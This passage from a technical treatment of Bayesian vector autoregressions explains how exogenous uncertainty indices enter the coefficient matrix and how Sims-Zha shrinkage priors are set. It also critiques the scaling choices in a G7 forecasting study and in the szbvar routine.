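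A model can treat some indices as exogenous and others as endogenous. On the evidence above, a sensible US model would keep geopolitical risk exogenous and give policy uncertainty, monetary policy uncertainty and probably equity volatility their own equations. With four lags, this model has 34 coefficients per equation and 272 in total. For the smaller G7 economies, it is safer to treat the US indices as exogenous, and national policy uncertainty is the index to test first.

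## Placing the uncertainty indices in the coefficient matrix

An uncertainty index that stays exogenous enters the model as an extra column of regressors. The easiest way to see this is to write the whole VAR as one regression. Take the Canadian model with four lags and the month of June 2010. The right-hand side of each equation uses a 1 for the intercept, the five macroeconomic series for May, the same five for April, March and February, and the four indices for June itself. In that order, these values form a row of 25 numbers. The forecaster makes such a row for every month and stacks the rows into a matrix $Z$. The model is then

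$$Y = ZB + U,$$

where $Y$ has one row per month and one column per macroeconomic series, and $U$ holds the errors in the same arrangement. The general row of $Z$ is

$$z_t' = [\,1,\; y_{t-1}',\; \dots,\; y_{t-p}',\; x_t'\,],$$

with a prime for the transpose, which turns a column into a row. It has $d = 1 + mp + k$ entries, so the coefficient matrix $B$ has $d$ rows, one for each regressor, and $m$ columns, one for each equation. With $m = 5$, $p = 4$ and $k = 4$, $B$ is 25 by 5:

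| Rows of $B$ | Regressor | Block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intercept | $\mu'$ |
| 2–6 | The five series one month ago | $\Phi_1'$ |
| 7–11 | Two months ago | $\Phi_2'$ |
| 12–16 | Three months ago | $\Phi_3'$ |
| 17–21 | Four months ago | $\Phi_4'$ |
| 22–25 | EPU, GPR, EMV and MPU this month | $\Gamma'$ |

If the last 24 months are held back for testing, $Z$ has 323 rows. $\Gamma$ appears transposed in $B$, which is a common source of mistakes. In the original equation it has a row for each macroeconomic series, but in $B$ each index has a row. For example, the effect of geopolitical risk on the oil price is in row 4, column 2 of $\Gamma$ and in row 23, column 4 of $B$.

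Sengupta and colleagues print the definition as $B = [\mu^\top, \Phi_1^\top, \dots, \Gamma^\top]^\top$, but the transposed blocks have different numbers of rows and cannot be placed side by side. The definition should be $B = [\mu, \Phi_1, \dots, \Phi_p, \Gamma]'$, without the inner transposes. Brandt's manual page *szbvar* (2017), for the R routine that the G7 study used, gives $B$ the same dimensions but puts the intercept after the lags, in row 21 here. The bsvars package manual, *Bayesian Forecasting with Large Vector Autoregressions* (2026), transposes everything and writes $Y = AX + E$, so each equation is a row and each index a column.

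### Every index enters every equation

All five equations share the same $Z$, so an index that enters one equation enters all of them and adds five coefficients. Some of these are hard to justify, such as the Italian model's coefficient for the effect of American newspapers' coverage of geopolitical risk in Italy on the price of West Texas crude oil. All seven country models forecast that same oil price, each partly from its own national indices, so they give seven different forecasts. A forecaster who needs a single figure has to choose one or average them.

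The shared regressors make the arithmetic simple. The least squares estimate is

$$\hat B = (Z'Z)^{-1}Z'Y,$$

which inverts one 25 × 25 matrix for all five equations. The Bayesian estimate with the standard prior has the same form, with extra terms for the prior.

Sharing regressors also affects the width of the forecast intervals. Hauzenberger, Huber and Onorante (2020), in *Combining Shrinkage and Sparsity in Conjugate Vector Autoregressive Models*, give the variance of the one-month forecast for this kind of model. It is proportional to

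$$(1 + z_{T+1}'\,\bar V\, z_{T+1})\; S,$$

where $S$ is a 5 × 5 matrix that measures the size of the errors and $\bar V$ measures how uncertain the coefficients are. The bracket is a single number, so it widens the intervals of all five series in the same proportion. Canadian geopolitical risk in its highest month was about nine standard deviations above its mean. If the prior on the index coefficients is loose, another month like that would add roughly $9^2/323 = 0.25$ to the bracket and widen every interval by about a tenth, even for a series that geopolitical risk does not affect.

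### Following a rise in an index through the months

The June value of an index appears only in June's row of $Z$. July's row contains June's unemployment, interest rate and other macroeconomic series, but July's indices. A rise in uncertainty in June can therefore affect July only by changing the macroeconomic series in June. From July on, a rise in June unemployment has the same effect in the model whether uncertainty or something else caused it.

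A small made-up model with one lag shows how this works. It has two series, the oil price $y_1$ and inflation $y_2$, and one index $x$ of geopolitical risk, all in standard deviations from their averages:

$$\begin{pmatrix} y_{1,t}\\ y_{2,t}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0\\ 0.1 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} y_{1,t-1}\\ y_{2,t-1}\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.2\\ 0\end{pmatrix}x_t + u_t .$$

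Geopolitical risk has no coefficient in the inflation equation, but it can still affect inflation through the oil price. If the index rises by one unit and stays there, the oil price rises by 0.20 in the first month and inflation does not change. In the second month, 0.9 of the oil price rise remains and the index adds another 0.20, for a total of 0.38. Inflation now rises by 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02, because it responds to the previous month's oil price. The table continues the calculation and also shows the effects of a rise in the index that lasts only one month.

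| Month | One-month rise: oil price | Inflation | Permanent rise: oil price | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 1.04 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.44 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.84 | 0.85 |
| Long run | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

After a one-month rise in the index, inflation peaks in month 7, although the equations contain no delay longer than one month. A model with only same-month indices can therefore produce a delayed peak, but only if the lags of the macroeconomic series generate one. In the G7 study's 12-month forecasts, six of the seven country models have a single lag, so in each of them one 5 × 5 matrix determines the timing of the effects of all four indices.

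Economists call the numbers in the table dynamic multipliers. Ocampo and Rodríguez (2012), in *An Introductory Review of a Structural VAR-X Estimation and Applications*, derive them for the general case. The effect $h$ months after a one-month rise is $\Psi_h\Gamma$, where

$$\Psi_0 = I, \qquad \Psi_h = \Phi_1\Psi_{h-1} + \dots + \Phi_p\Psi_{h-p},$$

and any $\Psi$ with a negative subscript is zero. Adding these effects up gives the response to a permanent rise, which in the long run is

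$$(I - \Phi_1 - \dots - \Phi_p)^{-1}\,\Gamma .$$

In the example this is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.1 & 0\\ -0.1 & 0.2\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\ 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}10 & 0\\ 5 & 5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\ 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\ 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Solving for the steady state gives the same result. The oil price is constant when $y_1 = 0.9y_1 + 0.2$, so $y_1 = 2$. Inflation is then constant when $y_2 = 0.1 \times 2 + 0.8y_2$, so $y_2 = 1$.

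These multipliers compare two forecasts, one with the index a unit higher than in the other. They can be read as effects of uncertainty only if the index is uncorrelated with the errors in every month, past and future, as Ocampo and Rodríguez assume. A bank failure that raises both uncertainty and unemployment, as in the earlier example, violates this assumption.

The long-run multiplier is also very sensitive to the persistence of the series. Here is the effect of the permanent rise on the oil price for other values of its own-lag coefficient:

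| Own-lag coefficient | After 24 months | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 4.3 | 20 |
| 1.00 | 4.8 | no limit |

The usual prior pulls the own-lag coefficient toward one, and the data are rarely sufficient to distinguish 0.99 from 1. Sengupta and colleagues discard parameter draws for which the system is unstable. This ensures that every remaining draw has a long-run multiplier, but the multiplier can still be enormous. For a two-year forecast, the multipliers at 12 and 24 months are better to report because they vary much less.

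Forecasters can also restrict the long-run multiplier. *Estimating TVP-VAR models with time invariant long-run multipliers* (2020) lets the coefficients of a VAR change over time but holds the long-run effect of oil price changes constant. The restriction significantly improved forecasts of GDP and the exchange rate for Norway and Russia. The long-run effect of oil prices on an oil exporter's GDP is plausibly stable, but it is less clear that the effect of a newspaper-based uncertainty index is also stable.

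### Adding lags of the indices

The obvious way to allow for delayed effects is to include past values of the indices:

$$y_t = \mu + \sum_{i=1}^{p}\Phi_i y_{t-i} + \sum_{j=0}^{q}\Gamma_j x_{t-j} + u_t .$$

Each row of $Z$ then ends with $x_t', x_{t-1}', \dots, x_{t-q}'$, and $d = 1 + mp + k(q+1)$. The rest of the layout stays the same, and the sum $\Gamma_0 + \dots + \Gamma_q$ replaces $\Gamma$ in the long-run multiplier. If $q \le p$, the extra lags don't reduce the number of usable observations, since the first $p$ months already serve only as lags.

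Sengupta and colleagues include four lags of the indices in their local projections but none in their forecasting equation. With $p = 4$, adding four lags would raise the number of coefficients from 25 to 41 per equation and from 125 to 205 in total. Covering the fourteen-month delay they estimate for US unemployment would take fourteen lags and 405 coefficients in total. Adding each index's average over the previous twelve months as a regressor would take only four more coefficients per equation, and would still let a long spell of high uncertainty affect the forecast more than a single month of it.

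### Using only past values of the indices

Nicholson, Matteson and Bien (2015), in *VARX-L*, leave out the same-month term and use the indices from one to $s$ months ago:

$$y_t = \mu + \sum_{i=1}^{p}\Phi_i y_{t-i} + \sum_{j=1}^{s}\Gamma_j x_{t-j} + u_t, \qquad d = 1 + mp + ks .$$

With $s = 1$ the size of $B$ does not change, but its last four rows now measure how last month's uncertainty helps to predict this month's economy. A forecaster can make the first month's forecast without assuming a value for any index, but must assume index values from the second month on. However, October's indices, which are available before October's unemployment rate, no longer help to forecast that rate.

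If $s = p$, these five equations are the same as the five macroeconomic equations in the joint nine-variable VAR, with 37 coefficients each when $p = 4$. The models then differ only in that the joint VAR also has equations for the indices, so comparing them isolates any loss of forecast accuracy from the exogeneity assumption. Comparing the same-month version with the joint VAR does not isolate this loss, because those models also differ in timing.

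### Keeping an index out of some equations

A forecaster may want to remove an index where it makes no sense, such as Italian geopolitical risk in the oil price equation. Removing it from all five equations is easy, since this only deletes a column of $Z$ and a row of $B$. Nicholson and colleagues' method makes this choice automatically by adding a penalty to least squares that either keeps all the coefficients on one index at one lag or sets them all to zero. The forecaster has to standardise the indices first, because the method needs every series on the same scale.

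Removing the index from the oil price equation alone is harder, because the five equations then no longer share the same regressors. With a common $Z$, the errors' covariance matrix $\Sigma$ cancels out of the efficient estimate:

$$(\Sigma^{-1}\otimes Z'Z)^{-1}(\Sigma^{-1}\otimes Z')\,\mathrm{vec}(Y) = \big(I_m\otimes (Z'Z)^{-1}Z'\big)\,\mathrm{vec}(Y).$$

Here $\mathrm{vec}$ stacks the columns of a matrix into one column, and $\otimes$ (the Kronecker product) multiplies each entry of the matrix on its left by the whole matrix on its right. The right-hand side is least squares applied to each equation separately. If the oil price equation omits an index that the other four include, least squares is still efficient for the oil price equation but not for the others. The errors in the oil price equation then contain information about the coefficients of the other four, which the forecaster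 can use only by estimating the equations together.

The textbook chapter *Vector Autoregressive models* sets this up as a system of seemingly unrelated regressions. It stacks the five equations into one column of 5 × 323 = 1,615 observations and places the five regressor matrices along the diagonal of a larger matrix of zeros. With one coefficient removed, each step inverts a 124 × 124 matrix instead of a 25 × 25 one. The posterior no longer has a closed form, so the forecaster alternates between drawing the coefficients and drawing $\Sigma$ thousands of times. This is manageable on a modern computer for five series but becomes an obstacle for a hundred.

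The standard prior cannot approximate the exclusion either. As Hauzenberger and colleagues explain, it gives the coefficients in each equation the same prior variances up to a scale factor, so a prior tight enough to remove an index from one equation removes it from all of them. The two usual alternatives, according to *Large SVARs* (2025), are a prior that treats the coefficients and $\Sigma$ as independent and Chan's asymmetric prior, which keeps many of the closed-form results.

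Hauzenberger and colleagues propose a third approach, which is to estimate the model with the standard prior and then set small coefficients to exactly zero in each posterior draw, separately for each equation. This often improved the accuracy of forecasts of US output, inflation and short-term interest rates. In turbulent periods such as the global financial crisis, however, it could make the forecast intervals too narrow, although the losses in accuracy were never large. This is a drawback for a model with uncertainty indices, because forecasters most want the indices to help in those periods.

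An index excluded from one equation can still affect that equation's variable through the other variables in the model. In the two-variable example, the index is absent from the inflation equation, yet a permanent rise in it still raises inflation by 0.50 after a year and by 1 in the long run. To keep geopolitical risk from affecting inflation, the forecaster would also have to remove the oil price from the inflation equation, which few would want to do. In a model as small as those in the G7 study, it makes more sense to keep the same regressors in every equation and drop an index entirely if it does not help to forecast any of the series.

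## Setting the shrinkage prior

The coefficient matrix of the Canadian model with four lags has 125 entries, and the prior needs a mean and a spread for each. Forecasters generate these 250 numbers from a rule instead of choosing them by hand. The Sims-Zha prior needs only seven numbers: five λs, which set the spreads, and two μs, which weight a few rows of artificial data.

### The matrix-normal-inverse-Wishart form

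The prior has two parts:

$$B \mid \Sigma \sim \mathcal{MN}(B_0,\ \Omega,\ \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma \sim \mathcal{IW}(\Psi_0,\ \nu_0).$$

The first part is a normal distribution for the whole matrix $B$, given the error covariance matrix $\Sigma$. $B_0$ has the same shape as $B$ and holds the prior means. $\Omega$ has one row and one column per regressor, so it is 25 × 25 here, and it governs how far the coefficients can move from those means. Stacking the columns of $B$ gives an ordinary normal distribution,

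$$\mathrm{vec}(B) \mid \Sigma \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mathrm{vec}(B_0),\ \Sigma \otimes \Omega\big),$$

so the coefficient on regressor $r$ in equation $i$ has prior variance $\Sigma_{ii}\,\Omega_{rr}$.

The second part is an inverse-Wishart distribution, a distribution over covariance matrices. $\Psi_0$ works like the sum of squared errors from an imaginary earlier sample, and $\nu_0$ is roughly the length of that sample. Forecasters like this pair because the posterior has the same form as the prior. Martin and colleagues point out that few other priors give a posterior that can be written as a formula.

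Sengupta and colleagues require $\nu_0 > m + 1$ because the prior mean of $\Sigma$ is otherwise infinite. The default in *szbvar*, the R routine they used, is exactly $m + 1$, or six, so it doesn't meet this requirement. The prior is still a valid distribution, and it has only as much weight as six months of data, compared with more than 300 months in the sample.

### Means and spreads

The prior mean $B_0$ centres each variable on a random walk. In the Canadian model, rows 2 to 6 of $B_0$ (the first lags) form an identity matrix, and every other entry is zero. The λs determine the prior spreads. In the table, $\sigma_i = \sqrt{\Sigma_{ii}}$ is the standard deviation of the errors in equation $i$. The scale factor $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the errors from a regression of variable $j$ on only its own lags.

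| Coefficient in equation $i$ | Prior mean | Prior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Own first lag | 1 | $\sigma_i\,\lambda_0\lambda_1 / s_i$ |
| Any other lag: variable $j$, $l$ months ago | 0 | $\sigma_i\,\lambda_0\lambda_1 / (s_j\, l^{\lambda_3})$ |
| Intercept | 0 | $\sigma_i\,\lambda_0\lambda_4$ |
| Any uncertainty index | 0 | $\sigma_i\,\lambda_0\lambda_5$ |

For most of its 12-month models, the G7 study chose $\lambda_0 = 0.2$ and $\lambda_1 = 0.05$, whose product is 0.01. Since $\sigma_i$ and $s_i$ are nearly equal, the coefficient on a variable's own first lag has a prior standard deviation of about 0.01, and the prior puts 95 percent of its weight between 0.98 and 1.02. For coefficients on other variables, the ratio $\sigma_i / s_j$ converts the units. Suppose a typical monthly error is 0.2 points for unemployment and 5 dollars for oil. The effect of last month's oil price on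 unemployment then has a prior standard deviation of 0.2/5 × 0.01 = 0.0004 points per dollar. An oil price 10 dollars higher would move unemployment by about 0.004 points, so the data must be very informative for the model to use the oil price.

Lowering $\lambda_0$ tightens every coefficient in proportion. It also widens the forecast intervals, because the routine sets the diagonal of $\Psi_0$, in the prior on the errors, to $s_j^2/\lambda_0^2$. With $\lambda_0 = 0.2$, this adds the squared errors of 25 imaginary months to those of about 326 real ones, without increasing the number of months that the routine divides by. The estimated error variance therefore rises by 8 percent and the intervals widen by about 4 percent. With $\lambda_0 = 0.1$, the intervals widen by 14 percent.

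$\lambda_1$ scales the prior on the lag coefficients but not on the intercept or the indices. The prior on the lag coefficients depends only on the product $\lambda_0\lambda_1$, so 0.2 and 0.05 give the same prior as 0.1 and 0.1. Sengupta and colleagues describe $\lambda_1$ as the tightness of own lags relative to those of other variables. The Minnesota prior makes that distinction, but Sims and Zha dropped it because they put their prior on structural equations, in which no variable is the dependent one and "own lag" has no meaning.

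$\lambda_3$ controls how fast the prior spread narrows at longer lags. When it is zero, the coefficient on a variable's twelve-month lag has the same spread as the coefficient on its one-month lag. Raising $\lambda_3$ shrinks the coefficients on older lags more strongly toward zero without changing $p$. The table shows the spread at each lag as a fraction of the spread at the first, for a model with twelve lags.

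| Lag | $\lambda_3 = 1$ | $\lambda_3 = 2$ | $\lambda_3 = 3$ | $\lambda_3 = 1$, monthly option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.0006 | 0.25 |

The last column applies when the user specifies monthly data. The routine then makes the prior on the twelfth lag as loose as the prior on the fourth lag in a quarterly model. The default setting is quarterly, so a user with monthly data who doesn't change it gets much stronger shrinkage on distant lags.

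$\lambda_4$ controls shrinkage of the intercept in the same way. In a random walk the intercept is the average monthly drift, so a low $\lambda_4$ stops the model from extrapolating past trends. With $\lambda_0 = 0.2$, $\lambda_4 = 0.1$ and a typical error of 0.2 points, the intercept's prior standard deviation is 0.004 points a month.

This prior on the intercept is too tight if the series is not quite a random walk. Suppose the coefficient on Canadian unemployment's own lag that best fits the data is 0.96. Unemployment averages 7.3 percent, so the equation needs an intercept of 0.04 × 7.3 = 0.29 to keep forecasts near that level, about seventy times the intercept's prior standard deviation. For this reason, Sims and Zha warn against treating the intercept and the lag coefficients as unrelated, and they add artificial data to link the two.

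### The dummy observations

Litterman had already used the idea, which goes back to the econometrician Henri Theil, of expressing prior information as invented rows of data. Sims and Zha use two kinds of row that apply to all equations at once. Take a model with two variables, two lags and one index, and let $\bar y_j$ be the average of variable $j$ over the first $p$ months of the sample. The rows are:

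| Row | $y_{1}$ | $y_{2}$ | Constant | $y_{1,t-1}$ | $y_{2,t-1}$ | $y_{1,t-2}$ | $y_{2,t-2}$ | $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of coefficients, variable 1 | $\mu_5\bar y_1$ | 0 | 0 | $\mu_5\bar y_1$ | 0 | $\mu_5\bar y_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of coefficients, variable 2 | 0 | $\mu_5\bar y_2$ | 0 | 0 | $\mu_5\bar y_2$ | 0 | $\mu_5\bar y_2$ | 0 |
| Initial observation | $\mu_6\bar y_1$ | $\mu_6\bar y_2$ | $\mu_6$ | $\mu_6\bar y_1$ | $\mu_6\bar y_2$ | $\mu_6\bar y_1$ | $\mu_6\bar y_2$ | 0 |

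The G7 model would have five rows of the first kind and one of the second. The forecaster adds these rows to the top of $Y$ and $Z$ and estimates the model as usual.

To see what the first row does, write it out for the first equation, with $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ as the coefficients on the variable's own two lags:

$$\mu_5 \bar y_1 = (\phi_1 + \phi_2)\,\mu_5\bar y_1 + u .$$

Dividing by $\mu_5 \bar y_1$ shows that the two coefficients should add up to one, give or take $\sigma_1/(\mu_5\bar y_1)$. In the second equation the left-hand side is zero, so the coefficients on lags of variable 1 should add up to zero. Under this prior, if a variable has been at some level for a while, the best forecast is that it stays there, whatever the other variables are doing. Raising $\mu_5$ strengthens this belief. As $\mu_5$ goes to infinity, the model becomes one in monthly changes, with a separate unit root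 for each variable and no cointegration (a tendency of wandering series to stay close to one another). When $\mu_5$ is zero, the rows have no effect on the coefficients.

The strength of these rows also depends on where each series starts. With $\mu_5 = 1$, the prior standard deviation of the coefficient sum is 0.015 for an exchange rate index that starts at 100 and has monthly errors of 1.5. For an inflation rate that starts at 0.5 percent and has errors of 0.35, it is 0.7, which barely restricts the sum. With one lag, $\bar y_j$ is the value in a single month and the sum of the coefficients is the first-lag coefficient, so the rows repeat the random-walk prior with a different and rather arbitrary weight.

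The initial-observation row is a month in which every variable equals its starting average, after $p$ months at the same values. It links the intercept to the lag coefficients. In the unemployment example, with other variables' coefficients at zero, the row pulls the intercept toward 0.04 times the starting level when the own-lag coefficient is 0.96. Raising $\mu_6$ pushes the model toward either having all variables return to their starting averages or having some with unit roots and no drift. Forecasters often use this row alongside the others because it still allows cointegration.

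Sims and Zha give what they call a heuristic argument for expecting such rows to help. A VAR with $m$ variables and $p$ lags can exactly reproduce any set of series that are polynomials in time of order $mp - 1$, which is order 29 with six variables and five lags. Least squares can therefore explain much of a sample as a smooth path fixed by the first few months, and such paths give implausible forecasts. Sims and Zha also report that the rows improved forecasts for a variety of economic series.

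Juillard (2010), in *Proposal for a Dynare interface to SWZ Markov Switching code*, lists benchmark values for macroeconomic software. For monthly data they are $\lambda_0 = 0.57$, $\lambda_1 = 0.13$, $\lambda_3 = 1.2$, $\lambda_4 = 0.1$ and $\mu_5 = \mu_6 = 10$. For quarterly data $\lambda_4$ is again 0.1 and all the others are one. Sims and Zha used $\lambda_1 = 0.2$ and $\lambda_4 = 1$ in their 1996 quarterly example. This disagreement is a good reason to follow Juillard's advice to vary the values. None of these benchmarks includes $\lambda_5$, because the only exogenous term in Sims and Zha's model is the constant.

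### The units of the indices

The prior spread for the uncertainty indices, in the last row of the table, has no scale factor. For lags, dividing by $s_j$ makes the prior the same whether the oil price is in dollars or cents. For the indices, $\lambda_5$ sets the spread per unit, so the prior depends on the units of each index. In the US model of the G7 study, one standard deviation is 58.69 units of monetary policy uncertainty but only 0.18 of logged policy uncertainty. The same $\lambda_5$ therefore makes the prior spread for the effect of a one-standard-deviation change 326 times larger for monetary policy uncertainty.

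The study's US model for 12 months ahead shows what this does in practice. It uses $\lambda_0 = 0.2$ and $\lambda_5 = 0.5$, so each index coefficient has a prior standard deviation of $0.1\,\sigma_i$ per unit. The third column of the next table converts this into the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise, as a fraction of a typical forecast error. The fourth shows how much of the least squares estimate survives the shrinkage, using

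$$\frac{T s_x^2}{T s_x^2 + 1/(\lambda_0\lambda_5)^2}$$

with $T = 323$ months and $s_x$ the standard deviation of the index. The formula ignores correlation between the regressors, so the shares are approximate.

| Index | Standard deviation | Prior spread of a one-standard-deviation effect | Share of estimate kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy uncertainty (base-10 log) | 0.18 | 0.02 | 9% |
| Geopolitical risk | 1.29 | 0.13 | 84% |
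| Equity market volatility | 8.02 | 0.80 | over 99% |
| Monetary policy uncertainty | 58.69 | 5.87 | over 99% |
| Any index after standardising | 1 | 0.10 | 76% |

The model shrinks the effect of policy uncertainty almost to zero and hardly shrinks the effects of two of the other indices. An economist would be unlikely to choose this prior deliberately, because it allows an ordinary rise in monetary policy uncertainty to have an absurdly large effect, six times the typical error. The amount of shrinkage also depends on the base of the logarithm. With natural logs, the standard deviation of policy uncertainty would be 0.41 and the model would keep 36 percent of the estimate.

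The forecaster can solve this problem by subtracting each index's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that $\lambda_5$ refers to a one-standard-deviation rise in any of them. The mean and standard deviation should come from the estimation sample alone, so that the test months don't leak into the prior, and the forecaster should use the same two numbers to standardise future values of the index. With several forecast origins, they need recomputing at each one.

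Boeck, Feldkircher and Huber (2022), in *BGVAR*, build the scaling into the prior instead. Their R package for multi-country VARs gives the coefficient on a weakly exogenous variable the prior variance

$$\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_s^2}\cdot\frac{\lambda_1^2\lambda_3^2}{(l+1)^2},$$

where $\sigma_j$ and $\sigma_s$ are the error standard deviations of the equation's variable and the exogenous variable, each predicted from its own lags, and $l$ is the lag, starting at zero for the same month. Their $\lambda_3$ is the tightness for exogenous variables, unlike the lag decay of the same name above. The change of units now cancels. This version also allows for persistence: an index that moves slowly has a small error standard deviation relative to its overall one, so its coefficient gets more freedom than standardising would give it.

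### What the software does with the indices

The routine behind the G7 study gives each of the $k$ index coefficients the same prior precision (one over the prior variance), $1/(\lambda_0\lambda_5)^2$, in units of the equation's error variance. It does not rescale the indices, so users have to standardise them first.

Setting $\lambda_5 = 0$ in *szbvar* gives the indices a flat prior, although the formula for the spread implies a standard deviation of zero, which would remove them from the model. This happens because the routine computes the precision only if $\lambda_5$ is positive and otherwise leaves it at zero. The indices therefore have practically no effect on the forecasts at $\lambda_5 = 0.001$, but at $\lambda_5 = 0$ their coefficients are as free as in least squares. The documentation specifies a value above zero, but its example uses zero, which is harmless there because the example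 has no indices. Setting $\lambda_4$ to zero likewise removes the shrinkage on the intercept.

Sengupta and colleagues chose $\lambda_5 = 0$ in 11 of their 14 models (seven countries, two horizons). They describe the positive values for Canada and Italy at 24 months as relaxed shrinkage, "allowing stronger transmission from uncertainty shocks". In the software, however, a positive value adds shrinkage, so only those two models and the 12-month US model shrink the coefficients on the uncertainty indices. In the other 11, the prior has no direct influence on these coefficients, which distinguish SZBVARx from an ordinary BVAR.

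A flat prior on four coefficients per equation is defensible with more than 300 months of data. But the search compared it with a badly scaled alternative, because each positive $\lambda_5$ on the grid restricted the coefficients on logged policy uncertainty far more than those on monetary policy uncertainty. The frequent choice of $\lambda_5 = 0$ is therefore weak evidence against shrinking the coefficients on well-scaled indices.

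A flat prior on the indices also interferes with the tight prior on the intercept. Logged Canadian policy uncertainty has a mean of 2.15 and a standard deviation of only 0.28, so its column in $Z$ looks a lot like a constant. In the unemployment equation that needs an intercept of 0.29, the tight prior holds the intercept near zero, but a coefficient of 0.135 on policy uncertainty adds the same amount in an average month, and the flat prior does not penalize it. That coefficient would also raise the unemployment forecast by 0.04 points for each one-standard-deviation rise in uncertainty, although it may reflect only the missing constant. Subtracting the mean from the index prevents it from standing in for the intercept.

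Demeaning the index also fixes the initial-observation row. The routine puts zeros in the index columns of every dummy row. With an index in its original units, the initial-observation row therefore expresses the belief that the economy stays where it started in a month with no uncertainty. Average uncertainty is well above zero, so that situation lies outside the data. With a demeaned index, zero means average uncertainty, which is presumably what the forecaster intends. Demeaning doesn't affect the sum-of-coefficients rows, because they concern only lags and also have a zero for the constant.

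The routine has another problem, which affects the lags more than the indices. Sims and Zha take $s_j$ from a regression of each series on its own lags. The routine runs this regression after putting the dummy rows on top of the data, so the series begins with several zeros and then jumps to its true level. For an exchange rate index that stays close to 100 and has a monthly error variance of 2, the jumps raise the estimated variance to about 70 with one lag, $\mu_5 = 1$ and $\mu_6 = 0$. This makes $s_j$ about six times too large, so the prior on all coefficients on that variable's lags is about six times tighter than the λs suggest. The oversized variance also enters $\Psi_0$, and with $\lambda_0 = 0.2$ it would make the forecast intervals for the exchange rate almost twice as wide as they should be. The rows of zeros remain even if both μs are zero.

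Series with values close to zero, such as inflation, are much less affected. If Sengupta and colleagues ran this version of the package, the λs they chose are not comparable with Juillard's benchmarks. A forecaster can avoid the problem by computing the scale factors from the raw data and writing the prior directly, which takes a few dozen lines of code.

### One pattern of shrinkage for all equations

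The product $\Sigma_{ii}\,\Omega_{rr}$ causes the restriction described earlier: if the prior on an index's coefficient is tight in one equation, it is tight in all of them. The ratio of the prior variances of any two regressors' coefficients is the same in every equation, because $\Sigma_{ii}$ cancels. This also rules out the Minnesota prior's extra tightness on other variables' lags, since each variable's lag is an own lag in one equation and another variable's lag in the rest.

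The form also correlates beliefs across equations. The covariance between the coefficients on index $r$ in equations $i$ and $j$ is $\Sigma_{ij}\,\Omega_{rr}$, so their prior correlation equals the correlation between the two equations' errors. If oil price and inflation errors have a correlation of 0.4, a forecaster who learned that geopolitical risk raises the oil price would also have to revise upwards the belief about its effect on inflation. Sims and Zha call this restriction "apparently unreasonable" when one starts from the forecasting equations. They find it easier to accept when one starts from structural equations with independent shocks. If the forecaster holds independent beliefs with the same spreads about each structural equation, the correlated beliefs about the forecasting equations follow.

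The most direct solution is the independent normal-inverse-Wishart prior, which gives $\mathrm{vec}(B)$ a normal distribution whose covariance matrix does not depend on $\Sigma$. Each of the 125 coefficients can then have its own variance, but the posterior no longer has a closed form. Neither does the marginal likelihood, a measure of how well the prior and model predicted the data, though EViews' *User's Guide* describes how to estimate it from simulation output.

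Independent prior beliefs across forecasting equations used to require much more computing time than independent beliefs across structural equations. Sims and Zha compared the two priors on six quarterly US series with four lags, using a 120 MHz Pentium. With independence across structural equations, finding the peak of the posterior took under a minute and each thousand draws took four minutes. With independence across forecasting equations, finding the peak took 2.8 hours and each thousand draws took sixteen minutes. The same calculation is trivial today, so the choice of prior for a five-variable model no longer has to depend on computing time.

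Chan's asymmetric conjugate prior allows different shrinkage in each equation while keeping a closed-form posterior. It rewrites the VAR in structural form, so that each variable depends on the same-month values of the variables ordered before it and the errors are independent across equations. Each equation then has its own prior, and the forecaster can estimate the equations one at a time. Since $\lambda_5$ can differ between equations, the prior on an index's coefficients could be tight in the oil price equation and loose in the interest rate equations. The prior on the forecasting coefficients is implied by the prior on the structural ones, so it is a little harder to choose by intuition.

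### Letting the data set the shrinkage

A hierarchical prior treats the tightness parameters as unknown and gives them their own prior distribution. Boeck and colleagues do this for the tightness of own lags, other lags and exogenous variables. Sanchez-Martinez and Woźniak (2026), in *Forecasting with Bayesian Panel Vector Autoregressions Using the R Package bpvars*, go further and estimate the whole matrix that takes the place of $\Omega$. They start from a matrix in which variances shrink with the square of the lag and constants are almost unrestricted, then update it with the data. The prior is still matrix-normal, so the restriction across equations remains.

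Their package, built to forecast labour markets in 189 countries, has another feature that would suit the G7. The prior mean of each country's coefficients is a global value, which the model also estimates. The effect of policy uncertainty on Canadian unemployment would shrink toward the average effect across the seven countries instead of toward zero. This seems sensible for the two US indices. It is less attractive for geopolitical risk, because a unit means something different in each country's index.

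Other priors give each coefficient its own amount of shrinkage. In a spike-and-slab prior, each coefficient comes either from a narrow normal distribution around zero (the spike) or from a wide one (the slab), and the model estimates the probability of each. Boeck and colleagues cite standard choices for the two variances: 0.1 and 10 times the squared standard error of the least squares estimate, with equal prior odds. The horseshoe prior avoids the either-or choice,

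$$\gamma_{j} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \lambda_j^2\tau^2), \qquad \lambda_j \sim C^+(0,1), \quad \tau \sim C^+(0,1),$$

where $C^+$ is the half-Cauchy distribution, which has a lot of weight near zero and a very long tail. A small $\tau$ pulls all coefficients toward zero, and a large $\lambda_j$ lets a particular one escape.

The table compares the horseshoe with a normal prior for a single coefficient. It gives the share of the least squares estimate that remains after shrinkage under each prior, by the estimate's distance from zero in standard errors. The normal prior's standard deviation and the horseshoe's $\tau$, which is fixed here, both equal one standard error.

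| Estimate, in standard errors | Normal | Spike-and-slab | Horseshoe |
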